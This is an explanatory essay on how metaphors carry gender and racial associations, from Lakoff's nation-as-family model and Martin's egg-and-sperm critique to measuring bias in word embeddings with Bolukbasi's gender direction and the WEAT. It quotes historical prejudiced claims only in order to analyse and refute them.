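The positive result means that the model links being good at maths with boys more than with girls, once its general preference for sentences about girls has cancelled out. A study of governors also needs to account for the model's general preferences, because a model that writes "he" for a governor may write "he" for every unnamed person. Researchers should therefore also test it on a role such as "resident" or "patient".

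Researchers also have to decide what the right answer would be. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive tests, where the right answer depends on how the world is, from normative tests, where it depends on how the world should be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed were what they call correlation tests, which don't specify either standard. For example, a correlation test might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

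The governor–father item has the same ambiguity. It could be written as a descriptive question about which family member usually stood for the ruler in eighteenth-century comparisons of the state to a household, or as a normative question about whether a modern textbook should use the comparison. "Father" may be the right answer to the descriptive question without implying anything about the normative one. A wrong answer to the descriptive question would be hard to interpret, though. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) left out the factual part of Wang and colleagues' tests because a model may fail it from lack of knowledge rather than from a refusal to distinguish between groups.

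Even a carefully defined score can leave out part of the answer. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) gives models the same choice ten times and measures how far the answers depart from an even split:

$$B=\frac{2\,|X-5|}{10}$$

Here X is the number of stereotypical answers. Ten stereotypical answers and ten answers that go against the stereotype both score 1, so the score shows how one-sided a model's answers are but not their direction. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten random answers seldom split evenly. A claim about bias therefore needs to give both the direction of the result and the score expected by chance.

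### "Mother tongue" and other hard cases

"Mother tongue" contains a gendered word and probably reflects an old assumption that children learn to speak from their mothers. But the phrase now means a first language, so "Her mother tongue is Finnish, which she learned from her father" is an ordinary sentence. This is much as Bowdle and Gentner's account of conventional metaphors would predict.

A "daughter cell" is one of the cells produced when another cell divides. The cell has no gender, and "daughter" conveys only descent, so the term doesn't sound odd when applied to cells in a man's body. The noun is gendered but carries no stereotype, unlike a description of an egg cell waiting for a sperm cell to arrive.

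People usually give the title "father of modern physics" to Galileo, Newton or Einstein, who were all men, so "father" is as factual as the statement about French kings. English speakers also call women the mothers of their fields. But even if each of these phrases is accurate and unbiased, a model trained on text that mentions far more fathers of sciences than mothers may be more likely to describe a founder as a man. Researchers could test this by inventing a science and asking the model to write about the person who founded it.

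The terms "master" and "slave" in computing are harder to judge. They describe an arrangement in which one device or process controls others. A reader has to know what slavery was to understand them but doesn't have to believe anything about who should be enslaved, so they aren't at fault under the distinction between knowing and endorsing. The usual objection is that they turn an atrocity into a routine label. That harm, if it is one, affects people who read the terms, especially descendants of enslaved people, and doesn't work through a stereotype. Corvi and colleagues include minimising the harm of oppression in their list of harmful behaviours, but it is debatable whether a technical label does this. Blodgett and colleagues would begin with the experience of the people affected. Developers can change the terms without settling the question, because "primary" and "replica" describe many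 of the same arrangements and take little effort to adopt.

### A test for classifying an item

A search for explicit stereotypes would miss many of these cases. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, look for a label for a group together with a behaviour or characteristic, as in "Women can't drive in the rain". That works for direct statements, but a metaphor can depend on a belief that appears nowhere in the sentence. Someone who wants to classify a metaphor can instead ask these questions in order:

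1. Does the metaphor describe a social group? If it demeans or stereotypes the group, and the text asserts the comparison rather than reporting it, the item is biased.
2. Does it describe a thing as behaving the way a stereotype says a group behaves? If so, compare the description with what is known about the thing. A false or one-sided description suggests that the stereotype has influenced it.
3. Otherwise, what does the comparison assume about a social group, and does it still make sense when the context contradicts that assumption? If it does, as with "mother tongue", the item records a convention that no longer depends on the old role.
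4. If it stops making sense, does the item say who held the assumption, and when? If it does, it documents an outdated role. If it doesn't, it needs a label before anyone uses it for testing or training.
5. Does anyone claim that the item makes a model biased? That claim needs a named group, a named harm and a comparison on sentences in which the metaphor doesn't appear.

The governor–father item describes a government rather than a social group, and it doesn't apply a stereotype to a thing. It makes sense only if the father has authority, and it names no period, so it relies on an outdated role that needs a label. A compiler could add "in older political writing" to the question, which would make "father" the correct answer to a question about history.

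## Gender, race and migration in scientific and political metaphors

Writers still describe nations as families, so a label such as "in older political writing" would suit the governor–father item but leave out its recent history. The linguist George Lakoff argued in *Moral Politics* (1996) that two versions of the nation-as-family metaphor divide American conservatives from liberals.

### The nation as a family

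In Lakoff's account, Americans think of the government as a parent and of citizens as its children, but they disagree about how a good family works. Conservatives imagine a strict father who sets the rules and punishes disobedience, and whose children become good and self-reliant through self-discipline and hard work. Liberals imagine nurturant parents, whose children learn to help one another. The same welfare programme can therefore look to conservatives like an indulgence that spoils the children, and to liberals like something any decent parent would provide.

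Lakoff named the conservative model after a father and the liberal one after a parent, much as SCAN uses "parent" for the government but "father" for the president and the governor. SCAN's pairs about a father, disobedience and punishment read almost like a summary of the strict-father model. The compilers drew on a catalogue from Lakoff's research group, which helps explain the resemblance. The items therefore follow one school's analysis of political language, and other linguists might have written them differently.

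The theory has had many critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker, reviewing one of Lakoff's later political books in 2006, objected that Lakoff caricatured both sides, and that people can notice a metaphor, question it and drop it. It is also hard to show that people's beliefs about families come before their political views, because someone might become a conservative for other reasons and only then start to admire strict parents.

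The father's sex matters less to the theory than the name suggests. A strict mother could enforce the same rules, and the same political conclusions would follow, because strictness is a view about raising children that men and women can both hold. The outdated idea about gender is that the person who sets the rules must be a man.

### The egg and the sperm

Scientific metaphors can assign gender roles even when no person appears in the text, which makes those roles harder to find than in a political metaphor that uses the word "father". In *The Egg and the Sperm*, the anthropologist Emily Martin (1991) examined the main textbooks from premedical and medical courses at Johns Hopkins University. The textbooks tended to describe the egg as something that "is transported" or "is swept" along the fallopian tube, while sperm "deliver" their genes, "burrow" through the egg's coat and "penetrate"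 it. Writers for wider audiences went further, with one popular account describing the sperm's "perilous journey" and two biologists comparing the egg to Sleeping Beauty.

The textbook authors also judged the two sexes by different standards. A section heading in one best-selling textbook called the formation of eggs "wasteful", because a female embryo has about seven million egg germ cells and a woman releases only 400 to 500 eggs in her lifetime. Martin asked why nobody said this about sperm. At 100 million a day for 60 years, a man produces

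$$10^8\times 365\times 60\approx 2.2\times 10^{12}$$

or more than two trillion sperm. That is about 300,000 sperm for each of the seven million egg germ cells, including all those that never mature.

The account of penetration was also partly wrong. Biologists had assumed that sperm force their way through the zona, a thick coat around the egg, by thrashing their tails, with some help from digestive enzymes. When a biophysics laboratory at Johns Hopkins measured the force, the forward thrust was extremely weak. A sperm's head moves mostly from side to side, with about ten times as much force, and the tail can't break even one chemical bond. Adhesive molecules on the two cells hold the sperm against the egg while the enzymes soften the coat in front of it. The measurements required only glass pipettes, a pressure gauge and a simple microscope, which had all existed for more than a century.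 This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the usual picture had discouraged biologists from checking.

For more than three years after this discovery, the researchers still described the sperm as the attacker, only a weaker one. When they changed their description, they wrote that the egg's coat "captures and tethers" the sperm. Martin thought this replaced one stereotype of women, the damsel in distress, with another, the spider in her web.

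Her most telling example is how Paul Wassarman named the molecules that bind sperm to eggs in mice. When two molecules bind, biologists usually call the protein with the pocket the receptor, and the smaller molecule that fits into it the ligand. Wassarman's diagrams showed pockets on the sperm and knobs on the egg, so by the usual rule the sperm would carry the receptor. But he called the egg's molecule the "sperm receptor" and the sperm's molecule an "egg-binding protein". He also compared their fit to that of a key in a lock. Written as sperm:egg::key:lock, the analogy gives the sperm the active part, despite the shapes in his diagrams.

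Sperm swim and eggs do not, as Martin acknowledges, so "active" has a literal basis that "heroic" lacks. She selected quotations rather than counting them, so her study can't show how common such descriptions were. She also didn't test whether reading them changed how students thought about women. She discloses that her husband ran the Johns Hopkins laboratory. She does establish that textbook authors gave a one-sided description, and that it matched a stereotype about men and women closely enough to make coincidence unlikely.

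Later biology describes a more active role for the egg and the female body. *Chemical signals from eggs facilitate cryptic female choice in humans* (2020) tested how sperm react to follicular fluid, which contains chemicals that attract them. Fluid from different women attracted some men's sperm more than others', but not consistently the sperm of the woman's partner. *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions* (2025) cites further experiments in which sperm reacted more strongly to a woman's secretions when her immune genes differed more from the man's.

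However, "choice" is also a metaphor, since a fluid that attracts some sperm more than others has no preferences. Martin had already objected in 1991 to the image of a choosy female who screens her suitors. Biologists also still use the older vocabulary. *A Practical Guide to Avoiding Biased Communication in Reproductive Biology* (2024) lists "cuckold", "coy" and "divorce" among the terms they apply to animals, and advises them to avoid metaphors altogether.

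Such language may also affect what scientists study. *The persisting presence of absence in female sex development* (2026) discusses the long-standing idea that an embryo develops as female because male signals are absent. It suggests that a process labelled "passive" attracts little research because there seems to be nothing to find out. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in knowledge it accounts for.

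*A Social Critique of Fertilization Research*, an Oxford University Press teaching resource for a biology textbook, expresses the comparison behind all these descriptions as a proportional analogy, man:woman::sperm:egg. People have used the analogy in both directions. Writers in the 1800s projected human courtship onto cells by describing the sperm as the egg's suitor. The resource also quotes a passage from an older book that reasoned from physiology to people and found "no justification for believing in the equality of the sexes". The book's 1982 revision omitted the passage.

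The public knows the picture as well. The Yale sociologist Rene Almeling interviewed 47 people in one city in the northeastern United States and asked them about reproduction. According to *Metaphors for human fertilization are evolving, study shows* (2023), most of them described sperm racing, swimming or fighting to reach a waiting egg, but many described two equal halves that form a whole:

| | Men (33) | Women (14) |
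|---|---|---|
| Active sperm and passive egg | 30 | 9 |
| Two halves of a whole | 12 | 10 |

Each column adds up to more than the number of people in it, so at least 14 of the 47 must have used both metaphors. Nobody described the egg as the active one. With only 14 women, all from the same city as the men, the difference between the sexes is uncertain. It is clearer that the older picture persists, since it appeared in 39 of the 47 interviews, more than thirty years after Martin's article. People who know the egalitarian version don't necessarily give up the other one, and training data that includes their writing will presumably contain both.

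### Women and "lower" races

The biologists in Martin's study used a metaphor to describe what they saw, but many nineteenth-century scientists treated an analogy as evidence. In *Race and Gender: The Role of Analogy in Science* (1986), the historian Nancy Leys Stepan described how these scientists believed that women were to men what "lower" races were to white Europeans, and used what they thought they knew about one group to explain the other. They also let the analogy guide their measurements, looking in one group for features of the skull or brain that they had reported in the other. They counted a resemblance as a discovery and tended to ignore measurements that did not fit.

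Scientists who compared women with "lower" races already believed both groups were inferior, so each half of the analogy seemed to confirm the other. This was a misuse of analogy by the standards of Carnot, who treated what his waterfall suggested about heat engines as a question he still had to examine.

The French surgeon and anthropologist Paul Broca used similarly circular reasoning about brains. Gould (1980), in *Women's Brains*, reports that Broca's data from four Parisian hospitals included 292 male brains averaging 1,325 grams and 140 female brains averaging 1,144 grams, a difference of 181 grams, or 14 percent of the male weight. Broca knew that men's greater height explained part of the difference but did not try to work out how much. He maintained that height could not explain all of it because women were known to be less intelligent than men, which is what his measurements should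 have tested.

This kind of material is easy to find. Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, includes *Sex and Society*, a collection by the American sociologist William I. Thomas that contains an essay called "The Mind of Woman and the Lower Races". The title puts the two groups side by side, so a method that learns from neighbouring words will register the pairing whatever the essay argues. Gould's essay has the same effect in a small way, since he has to repeat Broca's claims to refute them.

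Old scientific writing is therefore likely to contain associations that combine gender and race, but SCAN would not reveal them because none of its items mentions a race.

### Light bulbs, seeds and inventors

Martin and Stepan studied what scientists wrote. Testing whether a metaphor changes how readers judge a man or a woman requires varying the metaphor and keeping everything else the same. The psychologists Kristen Elmore and Myra Luna-Lucero did this with two common metaphors for ideas, a light bulb that comes on suddenly and a seed that someone tends as it grows.

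The Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?* describes an experiment in which 345 people each read one of three short passages about the computer scientist Alan Turing and his plan for a computing machine. In one version, "a bright idea" struck him like a light bulb that had suddenly turned on. In another, "the seed of an idea" took root and eventually bore fruit. The third was neutral. Readers of the light-bulb version judged the idea more exceptional than readers of the seed version did.

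Another experiment varied the inventor's gender. The film actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil worked together on spread-spectrum radio, a forerunner of modern wireless communication. Elmore and Luna-Lucero had 426 adults read about the idea, naming Lamarr as the inventor for half of them and Antheil for the other half. Readers thought Lamarr was more of a genius when her idea was described as growing from a seed than when it was described as coming on like a light bulb. The pattern was reversed for Antheil. *Metaphors bias perceptions of scientific discovery* (2016) also reports that participants judged women to be better creators of ideas than men under the seed metaphor.

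Elmore and Luna-Lucero attribute the results to the stereotypes that women nurture and men have flashes of brilliance. In their account, a metaphor helps an inventor when it matches the stereotype of that inventor's gender. Because they assigned the passages at random, the metaphor probably caused the difference between the groups. The role of gender is less certain, because the study compared one famous actress with one much less famous composer, who differ in more than gender. There also seems to be no published replication.

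The closest later work is less favourable to the idea. In *The Gardener and the Coach*, Grisham, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 1,630 current and former college students read an email from an imaginary professor. The professor compared teaching either to coaching athletes or to tending plants. Readers expected the coach to be more rigorous and less supportive than the gardener, and the professor's gender made no difference. The gardener also made much the same impression as a professor who used no metaphor.

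Grisham and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment, since their readers judged a teacher's manner rather than an inventor's genius, and the professors chose their own metaphors. But if nurturing metaphors generally suited women better, a sample of that size might still have shown some sign of it. For now, the evidence reasonably supports the claim that metaphors affect people's impressions, but only tentatively supports the claim that the effect depends on gender.

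SCAN includes the "ideas as seeds" mapping from Turney's original list, which matches "inspired" with "planted", "develop" with "grow", "succeed" with "blossom" and "fail" with "wither". None of these words is gendered, so a search for words like "father" would miss the whole mapping. If Elmore and Luna-Lucero are right, readers still connect it with women, so SCAN may contain more gender associations than its twelve gendered pairs. Turney's list has no light bulb, though it does match "light" with "knowledge" under "seeing as understanding".

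### Immigrants as floods and vermin

When politicians speak of a flood of migrants or an infestation, the metaphor describes people directly, whereas a seed or a light bulb describes an idea and implies any judgement about women only indirectly. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, measured such language about migrants in 400,000 US tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. They looked for metaphors from seven source domains: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war.

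Each source domain suggests its own remedy. If immigrants are a flood, the country is a container, and the obvious response is to strengthen its walls. If they are vermin, extermination starts to seem reasonable. Carnot made the same kind of inference when he reasoned from a waterfall to a heat engine. The choice of source domain therefore matters even to people who don't take the comparison literally.

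Mendelsohn and Budak gave each tweet a score for each domain, in two parts. For the part about words, a language model picked out the metaphorical expressions and assigned them to domains. The score is

$$\frac{\text{number of metaphorical expressions}}{\ln(\text{number of words}+1)}$$

so a six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. The logarithm keeps long tweets from losing too much of their score just for being long.

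The other part is meant to catch tweets that follow the logic of a metaphor without using its typical words. A program turned each tweet into a vector and calculated the cosine between that vector and the average vector of 8 to 22 sample sentences, such as "they flood in". Sample sentences worked better than the bare word "water", which gave too much weight to tweets about people literally crossing the sea. Mendelsohn and Budak added the two parts.

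To check the scores, they had members of the public label 1,600 tweets, with about eight judgements for each. These annotators disagreed a great deal about what counts as a metaphor. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers who tested the instructions on 80 tweets. The version chosen for the main analysis used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If at least 30 percent of annotators had called one tweet metaphorical and fewer had said the same of another, it would score the first tweet higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The scores are therefore too unreliable for judging a single tweet, but they can reveal average differences over hundreds of thousands.

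Conservatives used all seven kinds of metaphor more than liberals did. The gap was widest for war and water and narrowest for animals, vermin and parasites. More extreme conservatives used more of every kind than moderate conservatives. More extreme liberals used fewer water and commodity metaphors than moderate liberals, but more animal, vermin and parasite metaphors. Tweets with these creature metaphors also got more retweets, especially when the author was a liberal, though Mendelsohn and Budak don't claim that the metaphors caused the extra retweets.

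The tweets themselves help explain the odd results for liberals. When Mendelsohn and Budak examined the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each domain, they found that some authors used the metaphors in earnest. Others complained that officials hunted and caged migrants like animals, or condemned conservatives by quoting their talk of "rats" and an "infestation". Some used the metaphors to insult their opponents, as in a tweet that called Melania Trump a blood sucker. The scores don't separate these uses, so applying the same method to a model's training text would show how often people talk about immigrants as vermin, but not how often they mean it.

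Experiments on how these metaphors affect readers have given mixed results, some of which other researchers could not replicate. Mendelsohn and Budak's review includes studies in which animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration and water metaphors increased support for a border wall. In another study, animal and vermin metaphors increased support for privately run detention centres, but only among people already prejudiced against Latinos.

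Other experiments found the opposite. In one, comparing immigrants to animals and to an invading army reduced support for anti-immigration policies. In another, metaphors that cast refugees as criminals pushed right-wing populist voters away from their own side's position. One explanation is that readers notice a crude metaphor and question the argument behind it, but do not notice a familiar phrase such as "waves of immigration". If so, conventional metaphors deserve at least as much attention as shocking ones, even though a filter for offensive language would remove only the shocking ones and leave phrases such as "the father of the nation".

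## How gender associations appear in word vectors

A metaphor affects word vectors only through counts of neighbouring words. A program that computes the vectors processes "the father of the nation" as an occurrence of "father" close to "nation", just as it would process a report about somebody's actual father by counting which words occur close together.

### From counts to geometry

GloVe, the older type of word vectors that Czinczoll and colleagues tested on SCAN, makes the process easy to follow. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, describe two steps. The program first goes through the text and fills in a table X, in which X_ij is a weighted count of how often word j occurs near word i. It then adjusts the vectors to make this sum as small as possible:

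$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\left(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here w_i is the vector for word i, and u_j is a second vector for word j, used when j appears as a neighbour. The constants b_i and c_j adjust for how common each word is. The part in brackets is zero when the vectors reproduce the logarithm of the count exactly.

The function f sets how much each pair of words matters. With the usual settings it is

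$$f(x)=\min\left((x/100)^{0.75},\,1\right)$$

so a pair that occurs 100 times or more has a weight of 1, a pair that occurs ten times has a weight of about 0.18, and a pair that occurs once has a weight of about 0.03. A comparison that one author makes once adds almost nothing to the sum.

Each word gets only a few hundred numbers, far fewer than it has possible neighbours, so the program can't store every count separately. As a result, even words that seldom occur together can end up with similar vectors. This matters for gender because simple counts can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers assume a nurse is a woman and mention gender only when the nurse is a man. Counting just these phrases would suggest that most nurses are men. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to words for women,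 because it also depends on all the other words that occur around "nurse".

### Computing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender in this geometry by starting with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. The pairs included "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", "she" and "he", and the names "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives ten differences. These don't all point the same way, as they would if language were perfectly regular. One reason is that many of the words have other uses, as in "oh man!" and "man the station".

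Principal component analysis finds the line that the ten differences come closest to sharing. If d_i is the difference for pair i, scaled to a length of 1, the method looks for the direction g, also of length 1, that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(g\cdot d_i)^2$$

Each term is 1 when a difference lies exactly along g and 0 when it is at right angles to g. The analysis then finds a second direction that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. In the Google News vectors, the first direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and for far more than any other direction. With ten random vectors, the share declines gradually from one direction to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the first direction as the gender direction.

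They also checked whether the ten pairs matched what people mean by gender. Crowd workers listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers then sorted each word by whether its vector was closer to "mother" or to "father". The results matched the crowd's for 91 percent of the words gendered by definition and 85 percent of the stereotypical ones. The other pairs scored between 75 and 93 percent. The test confirms that the pairs capture gender, but a word's position along the line from one word of a pair to the other doesn't show whether it is male by definition, like "father", or only by association, like "football".

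### A worked example

Three invented word vectors, each with two numbers, show how the gender axis affects similarity. The first number is the word's position on that axis, with male as positive, and the second stands for everything else about the word.

| Word | Gender axis | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| father | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| mother | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| governor | 0.2 | 0.98 |

All three vectors have a length of about 1, so their cosines need no division:

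$$\cos(\text{governor},\text{father})\approx(0.2)(0.6)+(0.98)(0.8)=0.120+0.784\approx 0.90$$

$$\cos(\text{governor},\text{mother})\approx(0.2)(-0.6)+(0.98)(0.8)=-0.120+0.784\approx 0.66$$

The second axis contributes 0.784 to both results. The whole gap of 0.24 comes from the gender axis, which adds 0.12 for "father" and subtracts 0.12 for "mother". If "governor" had a value of zero on the gender axis, it would be equally close to both words.

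Real vectors have hundreds of axes, and none lines up neatly with gender, so the gap is harder to see and researchers have to compute the gender direction. The example also doesn't show where the 0.2 came from. It could reflect a metaphor, or just the fact that most governors have been men.

### Occupations and generated analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the line between "she" and "he" in the Google News vectors. The twelve occupations closest to "he" included "captain", "philosopher", "financier" and "boss", and the twelve closest to "she" included "nurse", "receptionist", "nanny" and "housekeeper". The position of "housekeeper" supports the suspicion that the housekeeper in SCAN's household mapping has a female association.

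Ten crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the vectors was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The vectors partly matched the stereotypes people recognise, but many occupations were out of order. The Google News vectors agreed more closely with GloVe vectors computed from web pages, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern isn't peculiar to news writing or to word2vec.

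The researchers also generated analogies automatically. They started from "she" and "he" and searched for pairs of words x and y with a high score on

$$S(x,y)=\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)$$

as long as the distance between x and y was at most 1, which excludes pairs of unrelated words. The results included she:sewing::he:carpentry and she:nurse::he:surgeon, alongside unobjectionable ones such as she:queen::he:king. At least five of ten crowd workers judged 72 of the 150 analogies appropriate, and at least five judged 29 of them stereotyped. Other researchers have since disputed how much analogies of this kind show about bias.

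### Direct and indirect bias

A correlation with crowd ratings doesn't measure how large the gender component is. For that, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias, an average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^c$$

The exponent c sets how strictly the formula measures bias. With c = 0, any word with a gender component, however small, counts as fully biased, which might suit a system that ranks job applicants. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the component, and the invented vector for "governor" would contribute 0.2.

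For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation is only mildly gendered, and the words at the extremes matter more than the average. The formula uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a word leans towards men or women.

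Gender can affect the similarity of two words even when neither is gendered. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Receptionists have no obvious connection with softball, but both words have female associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias, and they measure it by removing the gender component from both vectors, rescaling them to a length of 1 and checking how much of the similarity disappears:

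$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here w⊥ is the vector w without its gender component. If removing that component lowered the similarity of two words from 0.30 to 0.10, β would be 0.20/0.30, or 67 percent. β is also 67 percent for "softball" and "receptionist". It is −1 percent for "softball" and "pitcher", as one would hope, since pitchers play softball.

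Indirect bias matters for metaphors because many metaphors associate gender-neutral words with each other. If people connect growing a seed with women, as Elmore and Luna-Lucero's experiments about inventors suggest, this might appear as a similarity between "seed" and words such as "nurse".

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Bolukbasi and colleagues relied on crowd workers to judge what counts as a stereotype. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "female" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career" presumably associates "female" more strongly with "family". Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction times with the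 cosine similarity between word vectors.

The test needs four lists of words. In the version about careers, X is a list of eight male names, such as John and Paul, and Y a list of eight female names, such as Amy and Joan. List A has eight career words, including "salary" and "office", and list B has eight family words, including "home" and "wedding". Each name gets a score for how much closer it is to career than to family:

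$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the average scores of the two lists of names and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all 16 scores:

$$d=\frac{\underset{x\in X}{\mathrm{mean}}\,s(x)-\underset{y\in Y}{\mathrm{mean}}\,s(y)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\mathrm{std}}\,s(w)}$$

To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers regroup the names. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 names into two labelled groups of eight, and the p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original grouping does.

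The preprint of the study, by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, reports an effect size of 1.81 for careers and family, with a p-value below 0.001. The maximum is 2. The vectors were GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text. Other lists gave similar results:

| Comparison | Effect size |
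|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.24 |
| Maths and arts, male and female words | 1.06 |

Caliskan-Islam and her colleagues found every bias from the psychological literature that they looked for. They took the word lists from earlier studies of people, dropping only some names that were too rare in the web text, so they can't have picked words to suit their conclusion. Their vectors also contained accurate information. The gender associations of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of their workers in the United States who were women.

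An effect size as large as 1.81 means that the two lists separate cleanly, not necessarily that they are far apart. If every male name scored 0.01 and every female name −0.01, the effect size would be 2, although the names would barely differ. The 1.81 is not comparable with the 0.72 that psychologists found among 38,797 people, because it describes variation between words rather than between people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

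### What a metaphor adds

The vector for "governor" could be closer to "father" than to "mother" because writers compare rulers to fathers, or because newspapers have mostly written about male governors. The history of the language may also contribute. Jones, Amin and colleagues mention in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (2019) that "governess" once meant a female governor but came to mean a woman who looks after children. All of these influences affect the same counts of which words appear together.

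A metaphor will often leave only a faint trace in word vectors. Its two subjects are usually very different, so words about one rarely occur near words about the other, and GloVe gives rare pairs little weight. Even a whole article may have little effect. Brunet and colleagues estimated how removing each article from 20 years of the *New York Times* would change the link between men and science and between women and the arts, as measured by the Word Embedding Association Test. For the vast majority of articles, the effect was close to zero.

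However, when Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the link, less than 1 percent of the total, and computed new word2vec vectors, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing articles at random almost never made a measurable difference.

Brunet and colleagues also read the 50 most influential articles. Those that strengthened the association between men and science were mainly literal reports about men, including several obituaries of scientists and a list of 60 new members of a scientific academy, nearly all men. The association can evidently form without metaphor. Some influential articles contained none of the test's words for science or the arts, only synonyms, so text can change an association indirectly. The vectors of rare words changed most easily, which helps explain how removing 0.07 percent of the articles could reverse the result.

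By this reasoning, one essay that compares a governor to a father would have almost no effect on the vector for a word as common as "governor", but a habitual metaphor could have more. American writers refer to the "Founding Fathers" so often that "fathers" must regularly occur near "constitution", "nation" and "president", and GloVe gives full weight to pairs that common.

This is an inference from how the programs work and from an experiment on ordinary news articles. No published study seems to have isolated what metaphors add to the gender associations in word vectors. An experiment could do so by comparing vectors computed from a complete collection of text with vectors computed after removing the sentences that describe government as a household or a family. It would also need a third set, computed after removing the same number of literal sentences with the same words, because removing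 any sentences about governors and fathers could change the vectors for those words.

### Gender associations in two centuries of books

If the counts preserve old ways of writing, vectors made from old books should have stronger gender associations than vectors made from recent ones. Jones and colleagues tested this with English vectors that other researchers had computed for each decade from 1800 to 2000 from more than five million digitised books. For each of four subjects (family, career, science and the arts), they subtracted the average similarity to female words from the average similarity to male words. The average size of this gap fell from 0.054 to 0.019. Even the larger figure is less than a quarter of the 0.24 in the invented example of the governor.

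The gap between men and women narrowed mostly because women became more closely associated with careers and men with family. The links between women and family and between men and careers did not change significantly.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared vectors trained on American text with census data for each decade from 1910 to 1990. In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women had stronger female associations, and this relationship changed little over the period. The Google News vectors, however, matched people's stereotypes better than they matched employment. When Garg and colleagues used both women's share of each occupation and the crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues to predict associations in those vectors, only the crowd ratings remained statistically significant.

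The adjectives associated with women also changed. "Hysterical" was among the top five in 1920 but not among the top hundred in 1990, while "emotional" became more strongly associated with women. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the ranks of single words, which are noisy. Groups of words are more reliable. Adjectives about intelligence became more associated with women after the 1960s, while adjectives about appearance showed no clear trend. Ethnic stereotypes in the vectors changed too. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with those of white Americans, included "barbaric" and "monstrous". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive".

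Legal and political upheavals seem to change some associations more than others. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly vectors from Japanese books and magazines to show that female associations with work and politics declined before 1945 and rose afterwards, when women gained the vote and a constitutional guarantee of equality. The association between women and the home did not change significantly. Across 18 occupations, the correlation between female association and women's actual share of the occupation was 0.364, much weaker than the 0.90 for recent English web text. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (Ma, Peng and Zhu, 2025) reports that Chinese state-controlled media from 1950 to 2019 changed greatly in how they represented gender and economic class, while stereotypes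 of ethnicity, age and body type remained stable.

These studies can't separate prejudice from accurate reporting. Jones and colleagues give the example of a book about famous scientists from 1850 that discusses only men. The author may have been prejudiced, or women may have had little chance to become famous scientists. Their collection also came from university libraries, so it represents published authors better than the general public. Still, the decline over two centuries is good reason to expect that the age of a model's training text affects what the model learns. Some of the older associations may come from metaphors in that text, but none of these studies separated metaphorical sentences from literal ones.

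### Grammatical gender

In languages with grammatical gender, even the vector for an object's name can have a gender component that doesn't come from stereotypes. Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives agree with it. "Gobierno" (government) is masculine and "casa" (house) is feminine, so "casa" often occurs near the same feminine forms as words for women do. A program that learns from neighbouring words will pick this up. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compared languages and found that grammar had a larger effect than social associations. A Spanish version of the governor–father test could therefore show a gender gap between "gobierno" and "casa" even if nobody had ever compared a government to a household.

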